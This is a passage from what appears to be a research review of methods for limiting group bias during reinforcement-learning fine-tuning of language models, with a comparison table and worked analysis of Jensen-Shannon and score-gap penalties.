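| Dai and colleagues | Group size and average reward | Advantage | Reweighting |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Correctness across social groups | Reward | Penalty |
| Prabhune and colleagues | Entropy of answers | Reward | Penalty |
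| *FairLLaVA* | Internal states and group | Loss | Penalty |
| Demir and colleagues, word probabilities | Next-word distributions | Loss | Penalty |
| Demir and colleagues, average scores | Reward-model scores | Reward | Penalty |

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that tested a KL divergence between groups as a penalty in a language model's reward. The closest method is the Jensen-Shannon penalty, which is part of the loss rather than the reward.

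### Slowing the growth of bias

Demir and colleagues began with a small model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations that didn't mention people. It treated groups alike but was not very helpful. A thousand steps of ordinary GRPO raised its answers' scores but also made the answers differ more between groups. The reward model was part of the cause, because it gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man. GRPO cancels a bonus that applies to every answer to a prompt, but it doesn't cancel a preference for certain answers when the prompt names a certain group.

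The Jensen-Shannon penalty did well on tests with fixed choices, such as whether to approve a loan. In free text, the model inserted short remarks about the person's group, and its answers to the two prompts became less alike as they went on. This is probably because the penalty is an average over all the words. If the two prompts lead to completely different choices at one word in 300, the average divergence is 0.0023, and the penalty's weight of 0.1 reduces it to 0.00023.

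The penalty on average scores changes the reward for an answer with score r_i to roughly

$$(r_i-\bar r)\left(\frac1s-\alpha\,(\bar r-\bar r')\right),$$

where r̄ and r̄′ are the average scores under this prompt and its counterpart, s is the spread of scores under this prompt, and α is 0.1. If the gap is 2 and the spread is 1, the second factor is 0.8 for the better-scoring prompt and 1.2 for the other. As long as the factor is positive, the ranking of answers to each prompt stays the same, so in practice this penalty works like reweighting. That may be why it slowed the growth of bias without stopping it.

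A modified version swaps the words that refer to race or gender, so that the reward model can score both sets of answers under the same prompt. This removes any bonus tied to the prompt and can change which answers get the highest reward. Three other language models judged the answers on substance, tone, assumptions about ability and needless remarks about the person's group, and they gave this version the highest scores. Helpfulness improved about as much as with ordinary training, but no method kept the model as even-handed as it had been at the start.
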